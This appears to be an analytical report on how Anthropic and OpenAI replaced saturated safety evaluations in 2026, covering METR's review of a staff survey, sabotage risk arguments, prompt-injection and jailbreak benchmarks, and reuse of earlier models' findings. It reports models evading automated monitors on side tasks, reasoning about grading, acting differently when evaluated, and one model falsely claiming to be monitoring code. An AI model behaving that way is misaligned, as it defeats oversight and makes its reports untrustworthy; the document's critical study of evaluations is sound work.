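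Anthropic had also miscounted one of the five, who never directly answered whether the model met the threshold, even after the follow-up. Anthropic believed that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no. METR thought an accurate summary would be that 15 people put the chance below 50 percent after the follow-up and one did not answer directly. The *Risk Report* had also left out the word "modest" from the survey's description of the scaffolding improvements. This made the result sound slightly stronger than it was, because staff had only doubted that modest improvements would be enough. METR expected Anthropic to correct both points. The changelog in the revised edition of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) runs to 6 March and lists no correction to the survey, but METR only began its official review that day.

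The missing answer makes little difference to the result, since 15 out of 15 is almost as good as 16 out of 16. It matters more as a sign of how much interpretation went into what looked like a simple count. Anthropic had changed or reinterpreted almost a third of the original answers, but readers of the *Risk Report* alone would have seen only that no participant thought the model met the threshold.

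METR also doubted whether staff could answer this kind of question at all. Its randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity had made it sceptical that people can judge the effects of AI on their own work. It was especially sceptical of asking people who had not spent much time with a model how much better the model could get with improved tools. A larger sample would not solve this problem, because people can share the same misjudgement.

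Two more objections would apply even if the survey had been perfect. First, a model might greatly speed up AI research without replacing researchers entirely. If AI systems wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results, while humans only chose the direction, progress could become dangerously fast and the answer to Anthropic's question would still be no. Second, METR wanted an argument for Anthropic's assumption that AI research would be the first dangerous field that models automate. METR thought the assumption was probably right, but saying that risk is very low in every field is a stronger claim than saying so for AI research alone.

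Despite all this, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of use without any credible report that Opus 4.6 had substantially automated a dangerous field of research. Some of Anthropic's unpublished material was also evidence of lower risk, but it was not enough on its own. Without the outside evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion, asked for much more information, and rated some of the problems as critical.

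METR's agreement therefore doesn't show that Anthropic had enough evidence in February, when Opus 4.6 had not yet been used by the public. The months of public use since then are good evidence about Opus 4.6, but Anthropic will have no such record for its next model when it decides whether to release it.

For the next staff survey, METR recommended a larger sample, more neutral wording, and either an answer for "very unlikely (<1% chance)" or a question that let people enter any percentage. These changes would make the survey more useful, though staff might still misjudge the model. METR also suggested tracking signs that AI progress was speeding up, such as more efficient algorithms and spending on AI research. As for METR's independence, Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, but it allowed METR to publish strong criticism and redacted nothing.

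### Cyber tests without a threshold

The Responsible Scaling Policy set no capability threshold for hacking at any safety level, so no cyber test score could formally trigger stronger safeguards. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had saturated all of its current cyber evaluations, and that the company could no longer use them to track progress or get meaningful signals about future models.

On Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag challenges, Opus 4.6 succeeded on 93 percent of single attempts, compared with 79 percent for Opus 4.5 and 60 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Given 30 attempts, it solved every Cybench challenge that Anthropic ran. In Anthropic's wider set, which covers five categories, it solved 45 of 49 challenges, five more than Opus 4.5, as Mowshowitz noted. Anthropic counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 30 attempts, so a one in ten chance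 of success per attempt would usually have been enough.

Some of these tests had not reached their ceilings. On CyberGym, another cyber benchmark, the model scored 66 percent with one attempt per task. It also failed two of the seven challenges that involved breaking into vulnerable software on a remote server, a category that Anthropic considered effective for ruling out risk.

Anthropic had better evidence that the model's abilities had exceeded what its tests could measure. Its staff saw signs of skills they had expected only in later models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model for a week, partly by having it assist human experts, and found previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software. The model still could not do many of the hardest tasks. But contest puzzles can't measure how much a model helps someone look for flaws in software that people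 use.

Anthropic responded with new safeguards, including faster detection of misuse, and considered blocking malicious traffic in real time. It also planned harder tests. Anthropic acted without a formal threshold, but the lack of one left outsiders with no stated level of ability against which to check whether the safeguards were strong enough or had come in time. The gap lasted for months, and Mowshowitz (2026), reviewing the company's August assessment in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found it odd that cyber risks were still not among its core threats.

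### The sabotage risk report

When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later, more capable frontier model. Each report would meet the policy's standard for a model at AI R&D-4, so that compliance would not depend on a difficult and subjective judgement about whether the model had crossed that threshold. Anthropic published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February, a few days after the launch.

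Under the policy, crossing the AI R&D-4 threshold would have triggered two requirements. One was ASL-3 security against theft of the model, which Opus 4.6 already had. The other was an *affirmative case*, a written argument that identifies the most immediate risks from a model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend, and explains how the company has reduced those risks to an acceptable level. The sabotage report was supposed to be that argument. If the survey had indicated that Opus 4.6 crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to do little differently except declare the threshold crossed and perhaps finish the report sooner.

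Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* considers whether Opus 4.6 might misuse its access to an organisation's systems in a way that raises the risk of a later catastrophe, for example by tampering with safety research. It puts the overall risk at "very low but not negligible". The argument has four main claims:

- Models trained with Anthropic's current methods are unlikely to have dangerous goals that they pursue consistently across situations. This claim rests partly on experience with the similar Opus 4.5.
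- Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour found no evidence of such goals.
- The model is very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from those tests.
- The model's limited ability to reason in secret and to carry out complex long-term plans makes ambitious harmful actions very difficult while monitoring and security measures are in place.

The last two claims depend on what the model cannot do, so Anthropic still has to judge the limits of the model's abilities. Anthropic's automated tests had become poor evidence of those limits, particularly for long and complex work. The system card also reported that Opus 4.6 was better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without automated monitors noticing. The argument has other support, and Anthropic considered no single claim about the model's goals sufficient. But each new model that is better at planning or concealment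 will weaken the last two claims, and Anthropic will have to rely more on its training methods and monitoring.

The report also covers only one of the dangers behind the threshold. It deals with harm that the model itself largely causes, and leaves out threats in which humans intentionally play the central role. It also doesn't address the risk that a model could speed up AI research so much that safety work can't keep up, which could happen even if the model never sabotages anything. Anthropic discussed that risk in the *Risk Report*, where it again relied on the survey.

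METR published its outside review of the sabotage report on 12 March, more than a month after the launch and too late to affect the release. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, though some parts needed more analysis. On the same day, METR published a second review, which covered a revised text from 3 March.

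### Candour, precaution and missing evidence

Some critics thought the release breached the spirit of Anthropic's policy. Mowshowitz quotes Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who argued that the company's original commitments would probably have required it to pause development. But the requirements Anthropic listed for AI R&D-4 did not include a pause, and the company largely met them. Holding back the public release would not have removed the risk either, because Anthropic's staff were already using the model for research, and automated AI research would begin with that internal use.

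A stronger complaint is that Anthropic replaced its tests with something weaker once the model had passed them. The company had set pass marks for the tests in advance, but it set none for the survey that replaced them, and it partly reinterpreted the survey answers afterwards. It had also used the model to help repair the testing software under time pressure, and in the same round it changed the threshold for a virology trial. None of this shows bad faith, but each step left more room for judgement to a company that had an interest in releasing the model.

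In Anthropic's favour, critics know about nearly all of these weaknesses because the company disclosed them. Its system card included the original 11, 3 and 2 answers and the kernel result that most undermined its case. On another unfavourable finding in the card, Mowshowitz cites Dean Ball's warning that punishing a company for such disclosures gives it a reason to publish less. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision to release the model, though he thought the process behind it was breaking down.

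Being candid about the evidence doesn't make it any stronger, though. In 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 the stricter ASL-3 protections because it was no longer comfortable ruling out that the model needed them. It could more simply have treated Opus 4.6 the same way, as a model that might have crossed AI R&D-4, without first trying to settle the question with 16 opinions. This would have taken little extra work, since Anthropic was writing the affirmative case anyway.

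Wrongly ruling out the next threshold, AI R&D-5, would have had more serious consequences, because a company can't make up for missing security with a report published a few days later. AI R&D-5 covered models that could dramatically accelerate AI progress, and it required at least ASL-4 security, which is meant to prevent even governments from stealing a model. In February 2026, Anthropic had not yet worked out its detailed commitments for that level, and its only test was a preliminary measurement of how much its models sped up its own staff's work.

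## Which outdated tests developers kept and which they replaced

Anthropic published new results from the first of its two autonomy suites in the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, five months after saying it was discontinuing that suite. It used the results only to compare the model with earlier ones, and no longer to argue that a model was below a threshold. A test that keeps appearing in system cards may therefore no longer count towards release decisions. Readers can find out only by checking what the developer uses the test for in each successive card.

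### OpenAI's disallowed-content tests

OpenAI routinely checks whether its models produce content that its policies forbid, such as help with violent crime. It used to do this with a set of tests called the Standard evaluations. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026), these had become "relatively saturated", and the company had introduced a harder set called the Production Benchmarks. The new set contains conversations based on difficult examples from real use, chosen because OpenAI's models were not yet handling them well. The score is the share of responses that do not break the policies.

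OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) lists scores going back to GPT-5.1. The average across the eight categories rose from 91.6 percent for GPT-5.1 to 95.4 percent for GPT-5.4, then slipped to 93.1 percent for GPT-5.5 and 93.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of the three GPT-5.6 models. In nonviolent crime, every model listed scored at least 98.7 percent, so that part of the replacement test is already close to its ceiling. On gore, however, scores fell from 87.7 percent for GPT-5.2 to 70.8 percent for Sol.

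Small changes in these scores mean little. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all scored 100 percent on extremism, and GPT-5.5 scored 92.5. Every extremism score that OpenAI published in July and August fits a set of 53 conversations. If the test used that many, the whole drop came from four bad responses. The testing conditions also vary. In *GPT-5.6* (2026), an update from August, OpenAI measured safety at the models' lowest reasoning settings because most people use them that way, so the scores are not directly comparable with July's.

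OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) kept the Production Benchmarks and reported that Astra did about as well as Sol or better on all its safety evaluations. Sol had scored above 93 percent in every category except gore, so later models have little room to improve in those other categories. The benchmarks can still detect regressions, as they did with gore.

Tests built from older models' failures also tend to favor new models, because a new model won't necessarily fail on the same conversations. For example, one test in the Astra card uses jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, that automated attackers wrote to defeat earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 and Sol refused less often than Astra, and said it expected this because of how it had made the test. Half the jailbreaks came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used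 to produce training data, which makes Astra's result more convincing, but the test still favors Astra.

OpenAI has also added a method that uses recent ChatGPT conversations instead of a fixed set of questions. The new model rewrites the last response in each conversation, and OpenAI counts how often the result breaks a policy. For Sol, the method predicted about 8.6 violations of the harassment policy per 100,000 responses. A fresh sample of conversations can't become outdated the way a fixed test does. But OpenAI had changed the method so much since GPT-5.5 that it could not fairly check its earlier predictions for that model against what happened after release.

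### Prompt-injection tests at a perfect score

OpenAI's Connectors test measures how well a model connected to outside services resists prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in an email, web page or other material the model reads. GPT-5.1 resisted 64.9 percent of the attacks, GPT-5.2 resisted 97.1 percent, and GPT-5.4 resisted 99.8 percent. GPT-5.5 and Sol both scored 100 percent. OpenAI was still reporting the test in August, although it had warned in March that the test came from the same data it used for training. Even a perfect score therefore did not show that a model could resist new attacks.

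OpenAI dropped the Connectors test when it released Astra in September. It also dropped a harder test of attacks through search and function calls, on which scores had risen from 42.3 percent for GPT-5.1 to 91.0 percent for Sol. It called both tests saturated and replaced them with tests it had introduced with GPT-5.6, which were based on an automated attacker called GPT-Red. On attacks hidden in outside material, Sol scored 96.23 percent and Astra 99.79 percent. On attacks in which users try to override a developer's instructions, Astra scored 99.99 percent, and OpenAI called that result saturated too, one generation after introducing the tests.

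An outside test left more room to measure differences between models. Gray Swan, a company that develops attacks on AI systems, ran 1,810 selected prompt injections against Astra with safeguards on. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed 8.5 percent of the time against Astra, compared with 27.0 percent against Sol.

OpenAI replaced some conversation tests sooner. Before releasing GPT-5.4, it replaced an older jailbreak test, based on a public benchmark called StrongReject, with one in which attackers adapt over several messages. It had already added simulated conversations about mental health, because models were scoring near the maximum on earlier tests in that area. GPT-5.4 scored 98.5 percent on the new mental-health test, but GPT-5.5 scored 82.0 percent.

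Scores on HealthBench, which measures the quality and safety of medical answers, levelled off well below 100. GPT-5 scored 57.7 and the later Astra scored 58.3. OpenAI said in July that the test was approaching a "noise ceiling", where differences in score no longer reflect differences in quality, and recommended a newer version for clinicians. GPT-5 scored 46.2 on that version and Astra scored 64.7. OpenAI continued to publish scores on the old test for completeness.

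### Anthropic's refusal tests

Anthropic's basic refusal test measures how often a model gives a harmless response to a single harmful request. Opus 4.5 scored 99.78 percent. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic added harder tests because the older ones were nearing saturation.

By July 2026, scores on single harmful requests had fallen to 97.46 percent for Opus 4.8 and 96.34 percent for Opus 5, the lowest of the five models Anthropic compared. Opus 5's failure rate was about 17 times that of Opus 4.5. Harder questions are a more likely explanation than such a large decline in the models, but Anthropic mentions only "routine evaluation updates", so an outsider can't tell how much of the change came from the questions and how much from the models.

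The current version does distinguish between models. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 differ by about one percentage point, several times the stated margin of error. Anthropic traced the difference mainly to answers about illegal drugs and disordered eating that gave too much practical detail.

Anthropic also kept tests on which its models already had the maximum score. Opus 4.8, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 all scored 100 percent on single harmful requests about child safety. In longer conversations, where a simulated user gradually works towards something harmful, Opus 5 responded appropriately throughout only 86 percent of the time. The gap was wider for suicide and self-harm: Opus 5 scored 99.28 percent on single requests and 69 percent in long conversations, though the second figure has a margin of error of 9 points. Safety instructions in the consumer app raised the long-conversation score to 90 percent.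 The single-request and long-conversation scores are not directly comparable, because a long conversation offers more chances to fail and is graded differently. Still, the single-request results alone would suggest that there was almost nothing left to fix.

### From ruling out a threshold to comparing models

By July, Opus 5 had met all but two of the thresholds in Anthropic's old autonomy suite. It sped up the kernel task 449-fold with the standard scaffold, compared with 190-fold for Opus 4.6. It fell short on hard forecasting and on the compiler task, where it passed 80.91 percent of the complex tests, below the threshold of 90 percent.

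Some of the tasks can still rank models because their scores have no upper limit. Anthropic published those, along with the compiler task, and left out tasks scored from 0 to 1 that no longer separated recent models. It also made a harder version of the task in which a model speeds up the training of a small language model. On the original version, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 both reached speedups of nearly 70-fold. On the new version, which starts from code that is already optimised, Mythos 5 reached 8.4-fold and Opus 5 reached 14.2-fold, both still far above the 4-fold mark.

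In February, Anthropic said it might build longer tasks, but might also have to depend more on expert judgement. In July it relied on judgement. Its main evidence that Opus 5 had not crossed the autonomy threshold was that staff had used the model extensively and it did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers and engineers, particularly senior ones. Anthropic also combined results from 40 benchmarks into an index and measured how much AI was speeding up its own work. For competitive reasons, it publishes only a limited part of the speed-up measurement. Outsiders could check the old suite's scores against marks Anthropic had set beforehand, but they have to take most of the new evidence on trust.

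### Faster turnover in hacking tests

In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic uses five different evaluations in place of the cyber suite that Opus 4.6 had saturated. Anthropic also dropped CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known security flaws, because it had become saturated since Opus 4.6 scored 66 percent on it. In July, Anthropic added ExploitGym, which uses 869 real examples to test whether models can turn such flaws into working attacks.

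Several newer tests give partial credit, which is more informative than a pass or fail. In one based on OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for finding bugs in open-source software, a model has to find a flaw and then exploit it. Opus 5 made some progress on 79.4 percent of the targets and Mythos 5 on 80 percent, so a test of finding flaws alone would have made them look equally capable. But Opus 5 completed only 4 full exploits, while Mythos 5 completed 13.

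These replacements may not last long either. In July, Mythos 5 produced a full working exploit in 88.4 percent of trials on a test built from flaws in Firefox. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, Anthropic reported 78 percent for Mythos 5 and 70 percent for Opus 5. About six weeks later, OpenAI reported that Astra had scored 100 percent on the same test. OpenAI was concerned that exposure to old vulnerabilities might have affected the results, so it built another version from flaws dating from June to August 2026. Astra scored 39.0 percent on that version and GPT-5.6 Sol 11.5 percent, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a write-up of the launch. Astra's lower score may be partly because the newer flaws are harder to exploit.

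The UK AI Security Institute has also had to make its tests harder. It uses simulated company networks that a model must break through step by step. Opus 5 completed one network in 8 of 10 attempts. The institute had built a similar network with basic defences. No model had finished that one, but Opus 5's best attempt reached step 22 of 23.

Anthropic changed its biology tests less. To test whether the model could help with known weapons, it reused three older evaluations and changed only what was needed to keep them running. On one, a set of virology questions with images, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and human experts averaged 0.221. This reuse did little harm because Anthropic already treated the model as able to give such help and applied the corresponding protections.

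For novel weapons, where the test results still mattered, Anthropic added new scores to an existing test instead of writing a new one. The test has models predict how well RNA sequences perform an unknown function and then design better ones. Anthropic had been scoring the predictions across all the sequences and the designs by the best one only. It found that accuracy on the top 5 percent of sequences and the median quality of the designs distinguished recent models better, and began reporting those too. It kept the original scores for its comparison with 57 human participants.

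### A coding checkpoint with possibly faulty problems

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic also used 45 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified as a checkpoint for autonomy. The model had to solve more than half of them (22.5) to pass, and it solved 21.24 on average. In the same month, February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed. The audit found that at least 59.4 percent of them, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions.

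A few faulty problems could have kept Opus 4.6 below the bar. Its 47.2 percent success rate on the 45 problems is equivalent to solving 21.24 of them. If three of the problems reject every solution the model could produce, it can score only on the other 42, and its success rate on those is 21.24/42, or 50.6 percent.

It is unknown how many of Anthropic's 45 problems were among the 138 that OpenAI audited, or how many of the 45 are faulty. Both sets consist of difficult problems, so some overlap would be unsurprising, but OpenAI's rate of 59.4 percent can't simply be applied to Anthropic's set. If that share of the 45 had been impossible to pass, only about 18 would have been left, and the model solved more than 21. However, a faulty problem may still accept some correct solutions. Faults can lower a model's score, but a model that remembers the original fix from its training data may score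 higher because it produces exactly what the test requires.

The model missed the bar by only 1.26 problems, so even a test without faults could easily have produced a pass with a different choice of 45 hard problems. The miss had little effect on the release because Anthropic was already relying mainly on its staff survey.

Developers kept using SWE-bench Verified after the audit. In July Anthropic listed it among the general coding benchmarks for Opus 5, but no longer among the autonomy tests. In March OpenAI used the benchmark's problems to test whether models can control the style of their written reasoning, for example by using only lowercase letters. Faulty code checks hardly matter there, because the test measures how the model writes while working on a problem.

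### Old models inside newer tests

A test can also become outdated when developers use an older AI model to run it. In Anthropic's long-conversation tests, Opus 4.6 writes the simulated user's messages, following instructions from human experts. If newer models are better at steering a conversation towards harm, the test will underestimate what a determined user with a newer model could achieve.

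OpenAI's fairness evaluation relies on even older models. It checks whether a model gives stereotyped answers when a user has a typically male or female name. OpenAI chose more than 600 prompts that produced high rates of bias in GPT-4o-mini and used GPT-4o to grade GPT-5.4's answers. It then divided the result by 10 because the prompts were about ten times as difficult as those in ordinary use. A newer model might be biased on different prompts, and the factor of 10 may no longer apply.

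Keeping an old model in a test can be the cautious choice. OpenAI uses GPT-5 to check whether misbehaviour shows up in a model's written reasoning. It used GPT-5 as the monitor for both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, which makes the results easier to compare. A stronger monitor would probably notice more, so the test is more likely to understate how well misbehaviour can be detected than to overstate it.

### Which kinds of test lingered

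| Test | Models and scores | Called saturated | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Standard evaluations | Models before GPT-5.4 | By March 2026 | Production Benchmarks |
| OpenAI: Production Benchmarks, average | GPT-5.1 91.6%, GPT-5.4 95.4%, GPT-5.5 93.1%, GPT-5.6 Sol 93.0% | No | Still in use for Astra |
| OpenAI: Connectors | GPT-5.1 64.9%, GPT-5.4 99.8%, GPT-5.5 and Sol 100% | September 2026 | GPT-Red tests |
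| OpenAI: search and function calls | GPT-5.1 42.3%, GPT-5.4 69.7%, Sol 91.0% | September 2026 | GPT-Red tests |
| OpenAI: HealthBench | GPT-5 57.7, GPT-5.5 56.5, Sol 57.0, Astra 58.3 | July 2026 ("approaching a noise ceiling") | Still reported beside a newer version |
| Anthropic: single harmful requests | Opus 4.5 99.78%; later version: Opus 4.8 97.46%, Opus 5 96.34% | February 2026 ("nearing saturation") | Harder tests and revisions |
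| Anthropic: child safety, single requests | Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 100% | July 2026 | Still reported beside long conversations |
| Anthropic: autonomy suite, kernel task | Opus 4.6 190-fold, Opus 4.7 372-fold, Mythos 5 431-fold, Opus 5 449-fold | February 2026 | Kept for comparison only |
| Anthropic: CyberGym | Opus 4.6 66% | July 2026 | Dropped; ExploitGym added |
| Anthropic: 45 SWE-bench Verified problems | Opus 4.6 21.24 solved | No, but the parent benchmark has faults | Absent from Opus 5's autonomy tests |
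| Both: ExploitBench | Opus 5 70%, Mythos 5 78%, Sol 78.5%, Astra 100% | No, but Astra reached the maximum in September 2026 | OpenAI built a newer version |

Developers changed hacking tests and tests with adaptive attackers fastest. They kept tests longer when a high score was a good result, as with Connectors and child safety, or when the result could no longer change the safeguards, as with known biological weapons. Anthropic also kept its autonomy suite in its system cards, but the more serious problem is that no harder automated test replaced the suite for its original purpose.

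OpenAI was quicker to question bad results than good ones. GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5 on two tests of whether a monitor can detect problems in a model's reasoning. OpenAI examined the responses by hand, concluded that mismatched grading probably explained much of the decline, and said it would drop both tests until it had better versions. Its reasons were sound and it published them. But it kept using Connectors for another five months, even though GPT-5.4 had scored 99.8 percent on that test and OpenAI knew it overlapped with the training data. If developers mainly investigate tests with bad results, the faults left in their other tests will tend to make models look safe.

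Gaps in the published record also make it hard to judge these replacements. The cards for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 and Astra mention the Standard evaluations without giving their final scores, so readers can't tell how long those tests had been saturated before OpenAI replaced them. Both companies revise their tests and then publish new scores for older models. OpenAI warns that most scores from earlier cards shouldn't be compared directly with newer ones because policies, grading and data have changed, but it doesn't publish the old and new versions side by side. Without that comparison, a developer could make a test easier or harder between two models, and outsiders would see only a change in the score.

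## Safety findings carried over from an earlier model

A developer doesn't have to run every safety test on every new model. If it has already assessed a model that is at least as capable, it may argue that the earlier findings also hold for the new one. This argument is called a *predecessor comparison*. Despite the name, the earlier model is often a stronger model from the same company rather than the one being replaced.

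The argument has three premises:

- The developer assessed the earlier model, called the reference model, thoroughly enough and found its risk acceptable.
- The new model is no more capable than the reference model in whatever respect makes the risk possible.
- The new model's dispositions, tools, safeguards and uses are similar enough that equal capability means equal risk.

If all three hold, the conclusion follows and the developer would learn little from more tests. But any of them can fail on its own. A weaker model may be riskier than a stronger one because it misbehaves more readily, or because it is open to anyone while the stronger one is limited to a few vetted customers.

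Developers also use comparisons with earlier models to justify safeguards. Anthropic found it hard to say whether Claude Sonnet 5 could significantly help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons. But Sonnet 5 was broadly more capable than Sonnet 4.6, which the company already treated as having that ability, so it gave Sonnet 5 corresponding protections. If that comparison is wrong, users face unnecessary safeguards, whereas a developer that wrongly uses a comparison to rule out a danger may leave a model without safeguards it needs.

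### What a comparison saves

The expensive tests are expert red teaming and uplift trials, which both need people. In expert red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. Uplift trials measure how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. Anthropic says it may omit such tests for models that do not push the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its risk assessment.

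Reusing an earlier model's safety findings can save a lot of work. Anthropic published system cards for Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 within about eight weeks in the summer of 2026. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations of serious risks, so fully assessing each model could have kept the same specialists busy for most of that time. They could probably do more good by evaluating models that advance the frontier, or by developing better tests. When Anthropic released Opus 4.8, it was already developing new tests for novel biological and chemical weapons, and preliminary results made the company somewhat more confident that its existing models were below the threshold for that risk.

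### The same model with more computing power

OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro is GPT-5 Thinking run with parallel computing, which lets it pursue several lines of reasoning at once. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI called its safety results for GPT-5 Thinking "strong proxies" for the Pro version and did not rerun those evaluations. However, it also ran its biological evaluations on the Pro version, because parallel computing can raise scores and GPT-5 Thinking was already near the High threshold.

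In March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, but the system card covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking. Parv Mahajan and a co-author objected in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026), where "SOTA" means state of the art. They argued that GPT-5.4 Pro was probably the world's best model for several risky kinds of work, including biological research. On BrowseComp, which tests how well models find information online, it scored 89.3 percent, against 85.9 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 84.0 for Claude Opus 4.6. They found no public safety results for GPT-5.4 Pro or for GPT-5.2 Pro, which was released in December 2025.

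They had noticed the problem by accident, after spending $6,000 running a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro when they had meant to test GPT-5.2 Thinking. The Pro version did noticeably better. They later added a correction saying that the practice went back at least to an earlier model, o3-pro, that other people had already complained about it, and that the Pro versions were probably scaffolds around the Thinking models. They also thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because of OpenAI's other protections. OpenAI may have tested the model privately without publishing the results.

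If the Pro version is the same trained model, its dispositions should be much the same, but it is doubtful that its capabilities are. A model that gets several tries, as in the earlier hacking example, is much more likely to succeed at least once. A system that has to pick the right answer from those tries gains less, but it can still do far better than with a single attempt.

A reader of the post suggested that OpenAI might defend the practice by arguing that its own scaffold should be safe if the company has shown that the underlying model is safe even with a scaffold built by a malicious user. This is a good argument if the original tests gave the model many attempts and a capable way of choosing between them, but tests with one attempt per task did not cover what the Pro version can do. OpenAI's exception for biology was sensible because a modest gain matters most when the reference model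 is already near a threshold.

### What Anthropic reran and what it left out

Anthropic compares separately released models, so it has more to establish. In May 2026 it compared Opus 4.8 with Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model it had not made publicly available. Anthropic had assessed Mythos Preview with its full set of biological and chemical evaluations, including expert red teaming and uplift trials, and had concluded that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons because its open-ended scientific reasoning and strategic judgement were limited.

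For Opus 4.8, Anthropic ran five automated biology evaluations and no tests with human participants. Opus 4.8 mostly scored lower than Mythos Preview. On virology questions with images, it scored 0.47, compared with 0.574 for Mythos Preview. On two long tasks about acquiring and designing a virus, its end-to-end scores were 0.77 and 0.89, compared with Mythos Preview's 0.81 and 0.94. On nine more general life sciences tests, it did better on one, tied on one and did worse on seven.

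The evidence about chemical weapons was less direct, because Anthropic did no dedicated chemical red teaming for Opus 4.8. It relied instead on specialists' findings about Mythos Preview, and on Opus 4.8 being no more capable overall than Mythos Preview on the biology evaluations or on a test of organic chemistry. A model could be weaker at biology and still be better at some step in making a chemical weapon, so this comparison depends on the quality of the organic chemistry test.

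For Opus 4.8, Anthropic also reused its finding that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, and did not survey its staff again. Its capability index put Opus 4.8 at 155.5, between Opus 4.7 (154.1) and Mythos Preview (158.3), but Anthropic calculated these scores from 11 benchmarks, compared with 25 for previous launches.

Anthropic did collect some new evidence from staff use. In a sample of about 5,600 sessions, researchers flagged mistakes that a competent colleague would not have made. In one case, Opus 4.8 repeatedly claimed to be watching a set of code changes for errors when nothing was watching them. Anthropic acknowledged that such failures address only part of the threshold, because a model with serious weaknesses might still speed up research dramatically.

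Anthropic judged Sonnet 5's abilities broadly comparable to those of Opus 4.8 and therefore drew the same conclusion about novel weapons. It again ran only automated evaluations, but it tested several versions of the model, including one without its harmlessness safeguards, and reported the highest score on each evaluation. The conclusion for Sonnet 5 thus rested on the one for Opus 4.8, which itself rested on Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 was somewhat weaker than Mythos Preview, so Sonnet 5 could have been a little stronger than Opus 4.8 without exceeding Mythos Preview, the model that experts had examined. But an outsider can't tell from "broadly comparable" whether any difference was that small.

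Two models can score similarly on one test and very differently on another. On CyberGym, where models reproduce known security flaws, Anthropic reported 78.8 percent for Opus 4.8 and 83.1 percent for Mythos Preview. When the models had to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into full working attacks, Opus 4.8 succeeded 8.8 percent of the time and Mythos Preview 70.8 percent. A developer with only the CyberGym scores would think the models were nearly equal and would overestimate Opus 4.8, the newer model. If the newer model had been the stronger one, the developer could have missed a dangerous improvement.

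### When the new model scores higher

Opus 4.8 beat Mythos Preview on two of the biology evaluations. One tests whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past the checks at companies that make DNA to order. Opus 4.8 succeeded for seven of ten pathogens and Mythos Preview for none. Anthropic believed that Mythos Preview had taken a reasonable approach and that the automated grading had wrongly penalised it. This may well be true, but it means the two scores can't be usefully compared, because nobody knows what Mythos Preview would have scored with correct grading. Anthropic says it does not rely on the test to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

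The other result came from the RNA test described earlier. Opus 4.8's predictions had a correlation of 0.786 with the true values, against 0.768 for Mythos Preview. On the measure Anthropic added for the top 5 percent of sequences, Opus 4.8 scored −0.029 and Mythos Preview 0.214. Anthropic preferred this measure because a real project would build only the most promising sequences, so their order matters most.

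That is a good reason, and Opus 4.8's designs were also worse than Mythos Preview's. But Anthropic adopted the new measure after the newer model had done better on the original one, and a developer with enough measures to choose from can usually find one on which the reference model does better. Anthropic did publish the results that pointed the other way, but the comparison would be more convincing if it had also chosen the deciding measures before testing.

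Anthropic found that Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 on automated biological and chemical evaluations, and slightly better on some. Anthropic concluded from additional evidence that Mythos 5 was still the stronger model in this field. Automated scores this close can't rule out that the newer model is more capable, so the comparison depends on the quality of the other evidence.

### Lower capability with different risks

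Even if a new model is clearly weaker, its release may create risks that the reference model's assessment did not cover. Because Opus 4.8 was publicly available, unlike Mythos Preview, Anthropic had to consider whether it might undermine research at other AI developers or distort decisions inside major governments, two risks left out of the Mythos Preview assessment. Anthropic thought Opus 4.8 was unlikely to have goals that would lead it to do either, but admitted that it was much less able to monitor the model in other organisations than in its own.

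For these dangers Anthropic switched to a different reference model, Opus 4.7, which was already available to the public. Opus 4.7 was a better match for how people would use Opus 4.8, but it was also the weaker model, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the new model was less capable than the reference. Instead, it judged the increase in capability too small to raise the risk significantly.

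Dispositions can also change between models. During training, Opus 4.8 reasoned more than earlier models about how its answers would be graded, and in tests it more often mentioned that it might be under evaluation. In several agentic settings, it was also less resistant than Opus 4.7 to hidden malicious instructions, though safeguards closed the gap in practice. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 was less well aligned than its more capable Opus and Mythos models, so it would have been wrong to assume that Sonnet 5 was at least as well aligned because it was less capable.

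Sonnet 5's internal activity also appeared to differ between most evaluations and real use. Anthropic has so far seen only modest effects on behaviour. But if a model acts differently when it recognises a test, its test results may make it look more like the reference model than it is.

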